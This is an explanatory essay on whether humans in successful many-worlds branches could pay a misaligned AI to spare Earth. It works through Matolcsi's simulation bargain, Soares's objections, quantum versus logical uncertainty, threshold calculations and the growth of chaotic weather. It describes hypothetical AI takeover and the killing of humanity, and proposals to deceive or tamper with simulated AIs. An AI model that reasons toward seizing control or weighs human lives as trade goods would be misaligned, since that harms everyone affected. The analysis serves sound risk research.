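# Quantum and Logical Uncertainty About Alignment, and Whether Surviving Branches Could Pay a Misaligned AI to Spare Humanity

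## The bargain between branches and the two kinds of uncertainty

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence that pursues the goals its makers intend. Some researchers fear that a misaligned AI far more capable than people could take control of the world and kill everyone, if only because it has other uses for the Earth. A standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that values only the number of paperclips in existence. One argument that such an AI might have a selfish reason to let humanity live draws on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, under which history keeps dividing into separate branches. If humans aligned their AI in some of those branches, the survivors there will control enormous resources. They could use a small share to make paperclips, on condition that paperclip maximizers in other branches leave humans alone.

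David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, sets the offer at ten planets for one. Suppose that humans succeed in one of five equally weighted branches, and that every AI that takes over in the others wants paperclips. In those four branches, the AI spares Earth and takes everything else it can reach. In the fifth, humans and their aligned AI spread across space and turn ten planets into paperclips. Across all five branches, the paperclip maximizers give up four planets and gain ten, while humans give up ten planets and save four Earths. Both sides can consider this a gain because they value planets differently. The AI cares only about the total number of planets it gets, whereas many people would give up ten planets out of billions to keep their friends and children from being killed. Matolcsi concedes that a total utilitarian, who values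 each further planet of happy people as much as the last, would call it a bad deal.

In Matolcsi's own version of the scheme, the successful civilization simulates many societies on the verge of advanced AI, so convincingly that a young AI that has just seized power cannot tell whether it is in a simulation. If the AI binds itself to leave humans free on Earth for at least a billion years, before it is clever enough to test whether its world is real, the simulators give it ten planets outside the simulation. If it harms the humans, it gets at best a server to run on. Matolcsi equates this with "acausal trade", a bargain between parties who cannot communicate, because in both cases humans in luckier worlds give up resources to rescue humans in unluckier ones. He prefers the simulation version because it is easier to reason about, and because an AI with no interest in abstract bargains may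 still respond to a good chance that someone is watching it.

Matolcsi traces the general idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted on an internet forum in 2007, and notes that a version appears in the book *Superintelligence* under the name "Anthropic Capture."

### Branches, measure and trade without contact

Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a wavefunction, which can spread over several incompatible states at once, but anyone who measures the particle finds it in only one. On the usual textbook account, measurement makes the wavefunction collapse to that state. In 1957, the physicist Hugh Everett proposed that the wavefunction never collapses, so that every outcome occurs and an observer who sees one has counterparts who see the others. The resulting histories are called Everett branches. They no longer interact, so neither messages nor matter can pass between them.

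Branches differ in weight, or measure. A branch's measure is the square of its quantum amplitude, which is the number that the wavefunction assigns to it. A fair quantum coin gives half the measure to heads and half to tails, so after ten tosses each particular sequence of results has 1/1,024 of the original measure. "20% of branches succeed" therefore means that branches with 20% of the measure succeed, and simply counting branches would be meaningless. Miller and Turchin, writing about survival under many-worlds, explain measure with an example of two identical observers. A person should think it more likely that they are the observer with more measure. Philosophers of physics dispute why measure should guide choices in this way. Some try to derive the rule from principles of rational decision, and others simply stipulate it. The bargain assumes the rule, because the AI has to value a paperclip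 more in a branch with more measure.

Many-worlds is a minority view among interpretations of quantum mechanics. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* (2025) reports a *Nature* survey with more than 1,100 responses, mostly from physicists. Of these, 15% favored many-worlds and 36% favored the Copenhagen interpretation, a family of views on which a measurement yields one definite result and it is pointless to ask what an unobserved particle was doing. Only 24% thought their favored interpretation was correct; the others considered it adequate, or useful in some circumstances. If measurements have single outcomes, the successful branches do not exist, so no one could fulfill humanity's side of the bargain in this form. Some of the same reasoning would still apply to civilizations in distant parts of a large enough universe.

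Acausal trade is one proposal for how agents could trade across such a gap. The Alignment Forum's *acausal trade* entry describes two agents who each benefit "by predicting what the other wants and doing it", perhaps without any direct evidence that the other exists. The idea came out of debates over the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who consider only what their acts cause will both defect and end up worse off than if both had cooperated. But if each can predict how the other reasons, each has a motive to be the sort of player whose cooperation the other can count on. The EA Forum's *Acausal trade* entry calls this a "speculative form of cooperation", which seems fair, since nobody has observed it between parties with no contact.

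An AI that has taken over cannot inspect a branch where humans won, but it can infer from what it knows about people whether those humans would pay. The survivors have to work out what sort of AI would have beaten them and whether it would have spared the Earth. They must pay only if it would have, because an AI that expected its ten planets regardless would have no reason to spare the Earth.

There is a further difficulty about timing. By the time the AI decides what to do with the Earth, it knows that it lives in a branch where humans failed, and no payment will ever arrive there. An AI that values paperclips in every branch can still count the ten planets elsewhere as its return. An AI that cares only about its own branch gains nothing by keeping the deal, unless it is an updateless agent, one that follows the policy it would have judged best before it learned particular facts, such as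 which branch it is in. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads it gives you a large prize, provided it predicts that on tails you would have handed over a small sum. On tails it asks for the small sum. Someone who reasons only from the facts now in view refuses, having already lost the toss. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying had the better prospects. (Whether an agent should reason in this way when the coin is a mathematical fact, such as the parity of pi's millionth digit, is a separate puzzle that *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* takes up.)

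The survivors face the same temptation. In the comments on his essay, Matolcsi admitted that he wanted to commit now because he did not trust his later self. A million years after a safe transition, with all his friends alive, he might see ten planets as a lot to give up for people in another branch. One commenter replied that nothing a person does today would bind their later self.

### A quantum coin and a digit of pi

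The worked example assumed that humans succeed in one branch out of five. The obvious source for such a number is someone's estimate of the chance that alignment succeeds. Inferring from a 20% chance of success that 20% of branches succeed is valid for some kinds of uncertainty but badly wrong for others.

Stuart Armstrong's post *quantum versus logical bombs* isolates the difference between quantum and logical uncertainty with a thought experiment. A madwoman has attached a doomsday machine to a supercomputer that will calculate the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi, which nobody knows. The machine will kill everyone unless the digit is zero. For five euros, you may replace this trigger with a quantum one that spares the world in branches with one tenth of the total measure. With either trigger, a person who knows no more than this should put the chance of survival at 10%. Under many-worlds,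 though, the quantum trigger is certain to leave people alive in a tenth of the measure. The original trigger will either spare every branch or kill everyone in all of them, because the digit of pi is the same in each.

Uncertainty about the quantum trigger is quantum uncertainty. Each outcome happens in some share of the branches, and a person doesn't know which branch they will find themselves in. Uncertainty about the digit of pi is logical uncertainty, because mathematics has already fixed the digit and it is the same in every branch. Armstrong, who was interested in what people value, expected most of them to pay for the quantum trigger, because losing humanity in some branches seems less terrible than risking its complete end. Strict total utilitarians might be indifferent between the two. The difference matters more for a trade between branches, which needs survivors who could pay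 for something. The quantum trigger leaves survivors in some branches, but an unlucky digit of pi leaves none in any branch, even if everyone quoted a probability of 10% beforehand.

A single estimate can also mix quantum and logical uncertainty. Miller and Turchin imagine a person who guesses the tenth digit of pi and goes to sleep. Overnight, quantum events determine how seven coins land. The sleeper lives if the guess was right or if all seven coins come up heads, which has a 1 in 128 chance. The overall chance of survival is a little under 11%. But the sleeper wakes in every branch if the guess was right and in fewer than 1% of them if it was wrong, so the share of branches with a survivor is never 11%.

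They then apply the example to AI. Someone who expects disaster may think humanity could still survive, either because that expectation is wrong or through extraordinary luck. They point out that if alignment is easy, it is easy for every civilization that tries it, in every region of the multiverse. A war over Taiwan that interrupted the supply of computer chips, however, would slow AI development in some histories but not in others. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of survival has usually added up both kinds of possibility without distinguishing them.

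### Outcomes that history has already settled

Physical facts can make branches agree, just as logical ones can. Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid a few months from Earth and have measured its path so poorly that they give it a 20% chance of missing. The asteroid is already on a definite course, and quantum events over a few months will hardly change it. It will therefore either miss Earth in nearly every branch that starts from today or hit it in nearly every one. The outcome is overdetermined, meaning that present conditions lead to the same result in all but an astronomically small share of branches.

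The asteroid may follow quite different orbits in branches that separated millions of years ago, but pi is the same however early the branches separated. A claim about the share of branches that survive therefore needs to specify the moment from which it counts. Matolcsi relies on this when he asks why the bargain should depend on humanity's chances from now rather than from two hundred years ago.

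Computer programs commonly give the same result across branches. In an older forum argument about many-worlds, one participant described a ten-minute calculation whose correct answer is 63, but which returns 62 because the programmer made a mistake. During those ten minutes the world divides into a vast number of branches, and in practically all of them the computer displays 62. A user who suspected a bug might have given the program an 80% chance of being right, but that figure would reflect ignorance of the code, not the proportion of branches with the right answer. The participant thought humanity's fate might likewise be already decided, though nobody can yet tell what it is.

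The program's wrong answer depends on both history and logic. The programmer happened to type this code rather than some other code, and the output follows logically from the code and its input. AI development may well have the same structure. A company's choice of training methods depends on past events, but what those methods produce may depend largely on facts about learning that hold everywhere.

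Another participant objected that "practically all" is not "all". Cosmic rays sometimes flip a bit in a computer's memory. Suppose the chance of a given flip is one in 10<sup>12</sup>, and a heavily protected calculation fails only if 200 such flips coincide. The probability of failure is then 10<sup>−2400</sup>. At 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second, roughly the participant's estimate for all the world's computers, one failure would take about 10<sup>2370</sup> years. Branches in which it happens still exist. The Earth has no error correction, and its many chaotic processes magnify small disturbances. The participant was sure that humanity survives in at least some branches, but left open whether those branches are more like a change in the weather or a freak coincidence of cosmic rays. Even so, the participant thought that ignorance about how AI works accounts for more of our uncertainty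 than quantum events do. The bargain requires more than the existence of survivors, because a paperclip maximizer will want to know how much measure they have.

### Whether 20% means one branch in five

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, wrote an essay against the hope that decision theory would make a misaligned AI generous. Someone then suggested to him that, unless alignment is impossible, branches where humanity succeeds should have roughly comparable weight to branches where it fails, so a trade between them would be possible. Soares answered, in comments that Matolcsi quotes, that a 20% chance of success is not the same as success in 20% of the branches starting from here. He guessed that the result from the current position is "grossly overdetermined" and that people are unsure about the direction. By analogy, he said a careful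 person might allow more than one chance in a billion that something can exceed the speed of light, without supposing that one photon in every billion does so.

In the later exchange with Matolcsi, he said he thought we don't know whether the facts of computer science let a civilization muddle its way to alignment or put success far beyond ours, which is logical uncertainty. He also mentioned how open the public is to argument and how sensibly governments would respond if opinion shifted, which are features of the present world and might be equally settled. To show how little the survivors could then offer the AI, he used a share of 2<sup>−75</sup>, the chance of 75 fair coins all landing heads, though he did not present that number as an estimate.

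Matolcsi accepted the distinction between ignorance and a real division of branches, but he doubted that the division could be nearly so lopsided over a period of years, because "the world feels more chaotic than that". A nuclear attack on Taiwan might halt chip development, or the president of El Salvador might hear a good pitch for genetically enhanced babies and legalize the experiments. Many such events could affect whether anyone solves alignment without changing the facts of computer science, and the outcome would have to be remarkably fixed for none of them to matter. Soares thought that a ratio on the order of 2<sup>75</sup> between failing and surviving branches would not be especially shocking, because it would only mean that humanity was more than "a few epileptic seizures and a well-placed thunderstorm" away from the other outcome.

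So the two of them could agree on 20% and still disagree enormously about how many survivors could pay. That number depends on how much of the 20% comes from branches that will go different ways, and how much comes from not knowing which way nearly all of them will go.

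## From a credence in success to a share of paying branches

A paperclip maximizer deciding whether to spare the Earth can compare what it would give up in the branches AIs control with what it would receive in the branches humans control. Of the branches that start from some fixed moment, let q be the share, by measure, in which alignment succeeds. Let c be the fraction of its reachable universe that an AI loses by sparing humanity, and let f be the fraction of their own reachable universe that the survivors pay. Suppose for now that every branch contains the same amount of reachable matter, that every misaligned AI wants paperclips, and that twice as many paperclips are always worth twice as much to it.

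The AIs hold a share 1 − q of the branches and lose c in each, so sparing humanity costs them c(1 − q) in total. They receive f in a share q of the branches, which comes to fq. They at least break even when

fq ≥ c(1 − q), or equivalently q ≥ c/(c + f).

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the threshold share, q*. Below it, the survivors cannot offer the AIs as much as the AIs lose by sparing humanity. At Matolcsi's price of ten planets for one, f is ten times c, so q* is 1/11, or about 9%. In his example, one branch in five succeeds, which is well above the threshold, so the AIs gain ten planets for the four they give up. When f is much larger than c, q* is about c/f, so paying ten times as much lets the bargain work with about a tenth as many successful branches.

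The same condition holds if the AIs want different things. Soares objected that perhaps 1% of branches end in paperclips, another 1% in gold obelisks, and so on, and that the survivors would struggle to work out what had killed everyone elsewhere. In a footnote to *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi answers that the survivors only need the overall distribution of AI goals, which they could sample by simulating how such AIs come about. If obelisk makers control a tenth of the failed branches, the survivors spend a tenth of their payment on obelisks. The cost and the return to the obelisk makers shrink by the same factor, so q* doesn't change. Survivors who get the distribution wrong waste some of the payment, which has the same effect as a smaller f.

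Doubt about whether the survivors will keep their word also reduces the effective payment. One commenter supposed that a young AI would put the chance that they will at 50%. That halves the value of the offer and, when f is much larger than c, roughly doubles q*. This change is modest compared with some of those below.

It would take less to buy off an AI with limited ambitions. If it mainly wants to survive or to finish some bounded task, the last planet in a universe it already owns is worth very little to it, but a small share of a branch where it would otherwise have nothing could be worth a lot. A paperclip maximizer would be harder to buy off because it always wants more.

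### What sparing humanity costs

An AI that spared the Earth would give up very little raw matter. *A Map of the Universe*, a paper on the large-scale structure of the cosmos, estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> stars, and one planet is a negligible part of a territory that size. The AI would probably lose more through delay. An AI with no interest in people might turn the whole planet into a factory for space probes and make it uninhabitable. If it has to keep the Earth livable, it may need to build its first industry on Mars instead, and the expansion of the universe will carry some galaxies out of reach while it does so.

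Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Alien civilizations could increase this loss by claiming places before the AI reached them. Matolcsi thinks the nearest expanding civilization is probably at least 100 million light-years away, because if they were more common, one would already have conquered the Earth. He concludes that a year's delay loses at most one part in 100 million, or 10<sup>−8</sup>, and he would be surprised if sparing humanity delayed the AI by more than a year. Another participant in the debate guessed that the delay would be closer to a month, and that killing everyone would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources.

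If c is 10<sup>−8</sup>, Matolcsi's upper bound, and the survivors pay 1% of everything they have, then q* is 10<sup>−8</sup>/(10<sup>−8</sup> + 10<sup>−2</sup>), or about 10<sup>−6</sup>. Success in about one branch in a million would be enough.

But 1% of the reachable universe is a large payment. Matolcsi thinks people would "quite easily" provide one part in ten million. With c still at 10<sup>−8</sup>, that payment is again ten times the cost, and q* goes back up to 9%. So the bargain can work at a very high rate of failure only if the survivors are much more generous than his own account requires, or if the AI's costs are well below his upper bound. At a cost of one part in a trillion, even the smaller payment brings q* down to about 10<sup>−5</sup>.

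The cost could also be far higher. A commenter argued that an AI which holds back for a year gives a rival AI another year to appear, and stays exposed to other disasters in which it could lose everything. If sparing humanity added even a 1% risk of losing everything, c would be about 1%, and survivors who paid 1% would need to hold half of all the branches. Matolcsi accepts that a takeover might be extremely violent while the AI secures its position, but he doesn't see why hunting down everyone in Argentina would be an important part of it. If he is right, most of the danger to the AI has passed by the time it decides what to do with the people who are left, and delay is the main remaining cost.

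### A star for 75 coins

Soares's figure of 2<sup>−75</sup> comes from the same arithmetic, on the terms most favorable to the survivors. He imagined that success depended on 75 quantum coin tosses all landing the right way. The few survivors could hand over everything they had and still "struggle to purchase even a single star" for people in the failed branches. In the notation above, f is 1 and c is one divided by the number of stars within reach, so the threshold share is also about one over that number.

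Since 2<sup>75</sup> is about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>, Soares's figure corresponds to a reachable universe with that many stars. The estimate in *A Map of the Universe* is about 20 times lower and would put the threshold at 71 coins instead of 75, which makes no difference to his argument. The paper's figure for the whole observable universe, 6 × 10<sup>22</sup>, is closer to his, but most of those stars are too far away for anyone to reach.

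Several participants took 2<sup>−75</sup> to be Soares's estimate of humanity's chances, but he later said it was the "can you buy a star" threshold. He had wanted a fixed point at one end of a scale. People who can already hear the self-replicating factories approaching have almost no counterparts who survive from that moment, so they certainly can't buy a star. One can then move the starting moment back and ask when, if ever, the survivors become rich enough to buy one.

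His best guess was that if a population comes nowhere near solving alignment, branches in which those same people survive have far less measure than 2<sup>−75</sup>, so the correction doesn't mean that he expected the true share to be larger. He was less definite about the share from today. He agreed that it is much larger than 2<sup>−75</sup> in some worlds he considers plausible. For worlds where the Earth is doomed, he guessed that changing the outcome would take more than 75 well-chosen quantum bits, but he hadn't thought about it in detail and expected that arguments could change his mind.

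If the aim is to keep people alive on Earth, survivors must compensate the AI for the delay this causes, not for the loss of a star. If a year's delay loses the AI 10<sup>−8</sup> of what it could otherwise get, even survivors who give up everything cannot compensate it once q drops below about 10<sup>−8</sup>, roughly the chance that 27 coins all land heads. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued against Soares that the share must be much larger than 2<sup>−75</sup>, but he said that survival in one branch in ten billion would be "rough from a trade perspective". Matolcsi conceded the same about one in a billion if the AI has to accept a year's delay. Both found 2<sup>−75</sup> absurdly small, but a share can be much larger than that and still be too small for the bargain.

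### A credence as an average of branch shares

Nobody knows q. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance has, in effect, taken an average. If q were known, the chance of ending up in a successful branch would simply be q. Since it isn't, each possible value has to count in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is. Call the person's overall credence in success P. Then

P = (probability of the first value × that value) + (probability of the second × that value) + …

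Very different spreads of values can have the same average. One person might be certain that q is 20%. Another might think there is a 20% chance that alignment is easy, in which case all but a billionth of the branches succeed, and an 80% chance that it is hard, in which case all but a billionth fail. Both have a P of 20% and would accept the same bets on whether humanity survives. But if the threshold is one in a million, the first is certain that there are enough paying branches, while the second thinks there is an 80% chance that there are too few.

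Most people's beliefs are less tidy than either of these. The Beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, is a convenient way to describe a spread of beliefs about a share. Beta(a, b) gives each value q of the share a weight proportional to q<sup>a−1</sup>(1 − q)<sup>b−1</sup> and has mean a/(a + b). Beta(2, 8) and Beta(0.02, 0.08) both have a mean of 0.2, so both describe someone with 20% credence in success. These parameters are only illustrative and aren't based on evidence.

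Beta(2, 8) has a single hump and puts about 86% of its weight on shares between 5% and 40%. It fits the view that the outcome is open and that accidents over the coming years will push different branches in different directions. Beta(0.02, 0.08) has most of its weight near 0% and 100%. It gives a 73% chance that fewer than 1% of branches succeed, a 14% chance that more than 99% do, and a 13% chance of anything in between. This is close to Soares's view that the outcome is grossly overdetermined and that we don't know which way.

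### What failure reveals about the payers

The bargain matters only in branches where humans have already lost control, so its chance of saving them depends on how large q is likely to be, given that their own branch has failed.

For a given q, the chance of being in a failed branch is 1 − q. Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each value of q by that chance, then rescales the weights to add up to one. With a Beta distribution, this raises the exponent on (1 − q) by one, so Beta(2, 8) becomes Beta(2, 9), and Beta(0.02, 0.08) becomes Beta(0.02, 1.08).

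The mean of the first belief falls only from 20% to about 18%, while the mean of the second falls to less than 2%. They differ because a + b acts like the number of past trials a belief rests on. One more failure adds little to the equivalent of ten trials, but it makes up most of the evidence when the earlier evidence is equivalent to only a tenth of a trial.

A 1% payment and a year's delay gave a threshold of 10<sup>−6</sup>. Near zero, the Beta(2, 9) curve is almost a straight line with slope 90, so the probability that q lies below a small value x is about 45x<sup>2</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> at the threshold. For Beta(0.02, 1.08), the probability is very close to x<sup>0.02</sup>, which falls extremely slowly as x shrinks and is still about 76% at the threshold. Two people who both gave humanity a 20% chance beforehand would therefore come to opposite conclusions after a failure.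 The first could be practically certain that enough branches succeeded to pay for the Earth, while the second would think there were probably too few.

The result depends on how strongly the second belief favors the extremes. Someone with an intermediate belief, Beta(0.2, 0.8), also starts at 20%, but after a failure sees only about a 7% chance of too few payers. To reach Soares's pessimism about trade, one has to give substantial weight to the branches agreeing almost perfectly, not just somewhat.

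Failure is evidence of few payers because failed branches are common where alignment is hard and rare where it is easy. In the simple case above, where a billionth of the branches go against the rest, someone in a failed branch should put the chance that alignment was easy at about one in four billion, down from 20%. The bargain resembles flood insurance from a fund that belongs entirely to your neighbors. They can pay if your house flooded because of its own burst pipe, but if the river rose, their houses are probably under water too.

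These probabilities describe what a person might believe, but the AI will act on its own estimate of q. If it knew no more than the second person, it would still expect a share of nearly 2% after seeing humanity fail. It would accept the deal, because 1% of the universe in 2% of the branches is worth more than 10,000 times what it would lose from a year's delay. Nearly all of that expected return would come from the small chance that alignment was easy.

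But an AI capable of taking over the world would probably learn a lot about how hard alignment had been. Once it learned that q was far below the threshold, the offer would no longer appeal to it, at least if it acts on what it now knows. Matolcsi asks the AI to commit early, before it can test whether its world is real, which would also be before it knows much about q. An AI that did so, however, would be counting on payers who may exist only if alignment is easier than it really is.

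### How far the survivors can raise the payment

Matolcsi argues that if the odds of success are low, the survivors can pay more. He calls the figure of ten planets a "made-up number". A successful civilization that discovers how lucky it was can run more simulations and offer larger rewards until sparing people is the better choice by the AI's calculation. He thinks the odds would have to be very low before this took more than a small fraction of the survivors' resources.

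Solving the trade condition for f shows that the survivors must pay at least c(1 − q)/q, which is nearly c/q when successes are rare. If c is 10<sup>−8</sup>, success in 1% of branches requires a payment of one part in a million of what the survivors own. Success in one branch in 10,000 requires one part in 10,000, and success in one in a million requires 1%. Matolcsi's answer works well up to this point, and someone with beliefs like Beta(2, 8) would hardly need anything more. At one in ten million, the survivors have to give up a tenth of what they own. At one in 100 million they have to give up all of it, and at one in a billion they would need ten times what they own.

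They would probably stop being willing to pay before then. Soares suspected that the trade, if the surviving branches could afford it at all, would take almost all their resources and wouldn't be worth it to them. Matolcsi proposed relying on people who want their friends and children to live and don't mind losing a small part of a vast territory. Few of those people have any reason to give up nearly all of it.

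Running more simulations doesn't get around the limit. A paperclip maximizer that reasons well cares about the total payment across all branches, so a million simulations that pay ten planets each are worth as much to it as one that pays ten million. Matolcsi agreed when a commenter made this point. The commenter calculated that the survivors need to spend roughly c divided by their chance of success, however they split it up, and added that an AI that expects to win could run simulations of its own to counter the humans' and could outspend them. Matolcsi replied that the rewards take the most resources, and that there the AI would have to outbid people who value the Earth at far more than one planet. He still prefers many small payments, because the first AI to take over may not maximize anything so consistently. It might just notice that it is probably in a simulation and act accordingly.

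He also suggests ways to make the AI doubt its own estimate. The survivors could simulate civilizations less competent than theirs, so that an AI that sees a badly organized humanity cannot rule out better organized ones elsewhere. They could simulate a smaller cosmos, so that the AI suspects the real one is far larger. They could even tamper with a simulated AI's thinking to make it conclude that humans had almost no chance, so that no AI reaching that conclusion could fully trust it. He has ethical doubts about this last idea. One commenter thought that such tricks would work only on an AI with a poor grasp of decision theory. The tricks might change what an AI believes about q, but they don't increase the resources the survivors can offer.

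Survivors would also have trouble working out how much to pay. If they start from Beta(0.02, 0.08) and then see their own branch succeed, they should move to Beta(1.02, 0.08), which has a mean of 93%. On that evidence alone, they would put the chance that q is below one in a million at about 6 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. People in a failed branch who started from the same belief would put it at 76%. Both groups would be reasoning correctly from what they saw. So if almost every branch failed, the few survivors would tend to assume that their success was typical and offer too little, unless they could establish by other means how lucky they had been.

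The table shows how much difference the payment makes after a failure. The last two columns give the probability that q falls below the threshold, meaning too few branches pay.

| Survivors pay | Cost to each AI | Threshold share | Too few payers, Beta(2, 9) | Too few payers, Beta(0.02, 1.08) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One part in ten million | 10<sup>−8</sup> | 9% | 23% | 96% |
| 1% | 10<sup>−8</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | 76% |
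| Everything | 10<sup>−8</sup> | 10<sup>−8</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>−15</sup> | 69% |
| Everything | One star in 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>−22</sup> | 10<sup>−41</sup> | 38% |

For a person with the first belief, moving from Matolcsi's budget to a 1% payment removes nearly all the doubt. For a person with the second, raising the payment from 1% to the entire universe only reduces the chance of failure from 76% to 69%, because so much of their probability is on shares of paying branches that are many powers of ten smaller still. Even if the survivors offered everything they had for a single star, that person would still put the chance that the offer would be too small at more than one in three.

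## How quantum noise grows into large-scale differences

Two branches that separated a moment ago may differ only in the positions of a few particles. If they stayed that similar, humanity's fate would be the same in both, and the share of successful branches would be close to 0% or 100%. Anyone who expects a more even split has to explain how a microscopic difference can grow into a different society.

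Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, argue that small quantum differences grow all the time. They trace every successful everyday use of probability, including the 50–50 odds of a coin toss, to quantum fluctuations. Their first example is an idealized gas of billiard balls. A ball cannot have both an exact position and an exact sideways momentum, so it is always somewhat uncertain how squarely two balls will collide. For balls that travel one meter between collisions at one meter per second, they calculate a minimum uncertainty of 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup> meters, about a thirtieth of the width of a proton.

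Because the balls are round, a tiny shift in the point of contact changes the angle at which they separate, and the resulting uncertainty in position grows on the way to the next collision. Each collision multiplies the uncertainty by 1 + 2l/r, where l is the distance between collisions and r is the radius of a ball. For balls with a radius of 2.9 centimeters, the factor is 70. After seven collisions the uncertainty is still under half a millimeter. After eight, which take eight seconds at this speed, it is as large as the ball's radius, and the next ball to be hit differs between branches.

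Bumper cars would need 25 collisions. For molecules of air and water, the formula gives less than one, so it no longer strictly applies. In air, the uncertainty is larger than a molecule's radius even before the first collision, and in water it becomes larger after a single collision. A nitrogen molecule in ordinary air collides about a billion times a second, so the molecules' positions differ between branches almost at once.

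The billiard estimate leaves out friction, and few balls on a real table collide eight times at full speed. The coin toss is a more practical test. The nerve signals that make a hand flip and catch the coin vary in timing by about a millisecond. Albrecht and Phillips estimate that this changes the coin's flight by about half a turn, enough to make heads and tails equally likely. Other researchers have attributed the variation to molecules jostling the ion channels in nerve cells, the gates that let electrical charge through. If the jostling is quantum in origin, so is the variation in timing.

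However, the calculation uses values that favor a large effect. The coin is only one centimeter across, spins more than 600 times a second and leaves the hand at ten meters per second, fast enough to rise about five meters. For a two-centimeter coin that rises 80 centimeters, the same formula gives less than a tenth of a turn. Many ordinary tosses may therefore come out the same way in most branches that divide just before the flip. Albrecht and Phillips admit that they have probably neglected significant factors and offer the calculation only as a plausibility argument.

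Their claim also covers only randomness in physical systems, which matters for the bargain. They explicitly exclude the probability that a scientist assigns to a theory before seeing the data, which they call a state of mind. Soares's uncertainty about whether alignment is beyond our civilization is largely of the kind they exclude. The physicist Sean Carroll suggested bets on the millionth digit of pi as a counterexample. They answered that such a bet is fair only because people choose the digit's position without regard to its value, and that this choice depends on noisy neurons or something like a roulette wheel. On their account, quantum noise can affect which digit people bet on, but not what that digit is.

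### From molecules to the weather

In a simple chaotic system, a small error grows exponentially. Each tenfold reduction in the starting error therefore makes a forecast last longer by the same amount of time, so a precise enough measurement could in principle support a forecast of any length. In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that fluids with many scales of motion are less predictable. He thought that two almost identical states would become as different as two random ones within a finite time that "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error" (quoted in Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, 2026).

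The reason is that small eddies turn over faster than large ones. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy's turnover time is proportional to its size raised to the power 2/3, so an eddy half as wide takes about 37% less time. Suppose an error takes one turnover to spread from eddies of one size to eddies twice as wide. Each smaller starting scale then adds a shorter delay, and even infinitely many of these delays add up to only 2.7 times the largest eddy's turnover time.

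Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*, asked whether the random motion of molecules could start this process without any larger disturbance. No computer can solve the full equations for such violent turbulence, so they used a simplified model that represents the flow at each length scale with a single complex number. In this model, thermal noise was enough. The time it took to randomize eddies of size ℓ was

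t = 3.4 ε<sup>−1/3</sup> ℓ<sup>2/3</sup>,

where ε is the rate at which the turbulence loses energy. With their values for air near the ground, that comes to about two seconds for eddies ten centimeters across and 17 minutes for eddies one kilometer across. Nobody has yet confirmed the result with the full equations. A single butterfly may be a poor way to start the process, because a disturbance at the smallest scales can shrink before it grows, as Valadão and colleagues point out. But thermal noise is present everywhere and limits how far the disturbance can shrink.

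Once differences span more than a few kilometers, thunderstorms cause much of their growth. Rising moist air releases heat as its water vapor condenses, which strengthens the updraft, so a slight difference in temperature can change where a storm forms or how hard it rains. *When tiny convective spread affects a midlatitude jet* (Groot and Riemer, 2025) describes an average sequence that earlier researchers found in weather models. Differences grow mainly inside storms for the first 12 hours. For the next 36 hours, air flowing out of the storm tops carries them into the surrounding winds, and after that the large-scale flow amplifies them. Groot and Riemer simulated three storm systems near the jet stream over Europe in June 2019, using 50 starting states that differed by a thousandth of normal forecast uncertainty. One system followed the whole sequence. Another met an unusually straight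 stretch of the jet and hardly disturbed it, and the third showed little beyond the first stage. An individual storm may therefore have little effect on the wider weather, but the atmosphere always contains many storms.

In *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*, Judt (2018) ran a global weather model with a four-kilometer grid, then repeated parts of the run after adding random temperature differences of about a hundredth of a degree. For the first two days, the differences between runs grew mainly through thunderstorms and similar weather. From then until day 13, they grew with the large storms that draw their energy from the contrast between warm and cold regions. Judt estimated that after two to three weeks, the runs would be no more alike than the normal climate alone would make them.

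Small weather systems diverge sooner. In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) started forecasts with errors a tenth as large as those in current practice. Features smaller than 200 kilometers became unpredictable in less than three days, and those smaller than 1,000 kilometers in less than ten. By day 15, even the largest midlatitude weather systems had diverged. One forecast showed extreme cold in most of the United States and slightly above-normal temperatures in northern Europe, when in reality northern Europe had the cold spell. Žagar and Szunyogh questioned the study's methods, prompting a *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020). Judt, however, had reached a similar limit with a different model.

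All these weather experiments began with disturbances much larger than a single quantum event, but that probably makes little difference to the timing. Zhang and colleagues fitted a growth curve to their results and concluded that reducing the starting error further would delay the divergence by perhaps hours or even minutes. Bandak and colleagues' figure of 17 minutes also suggests that disturbances grow quickly from the scale of molecules to that of kilometer-wide eddies.

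Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its output matched the weather that followed. The matched forecasts retained some skill for 33 days, which seems to contradict the two-week limit. The result shows that, with hindsight, one can find a starting state from which GraphCast follows the real weather for a month. That is a separate question from how quickly nearly identical atmospheres diverge, which is what matters for branches. Vonich and Hakim's definition of predictability deliberately sets aside the speed of error growth.

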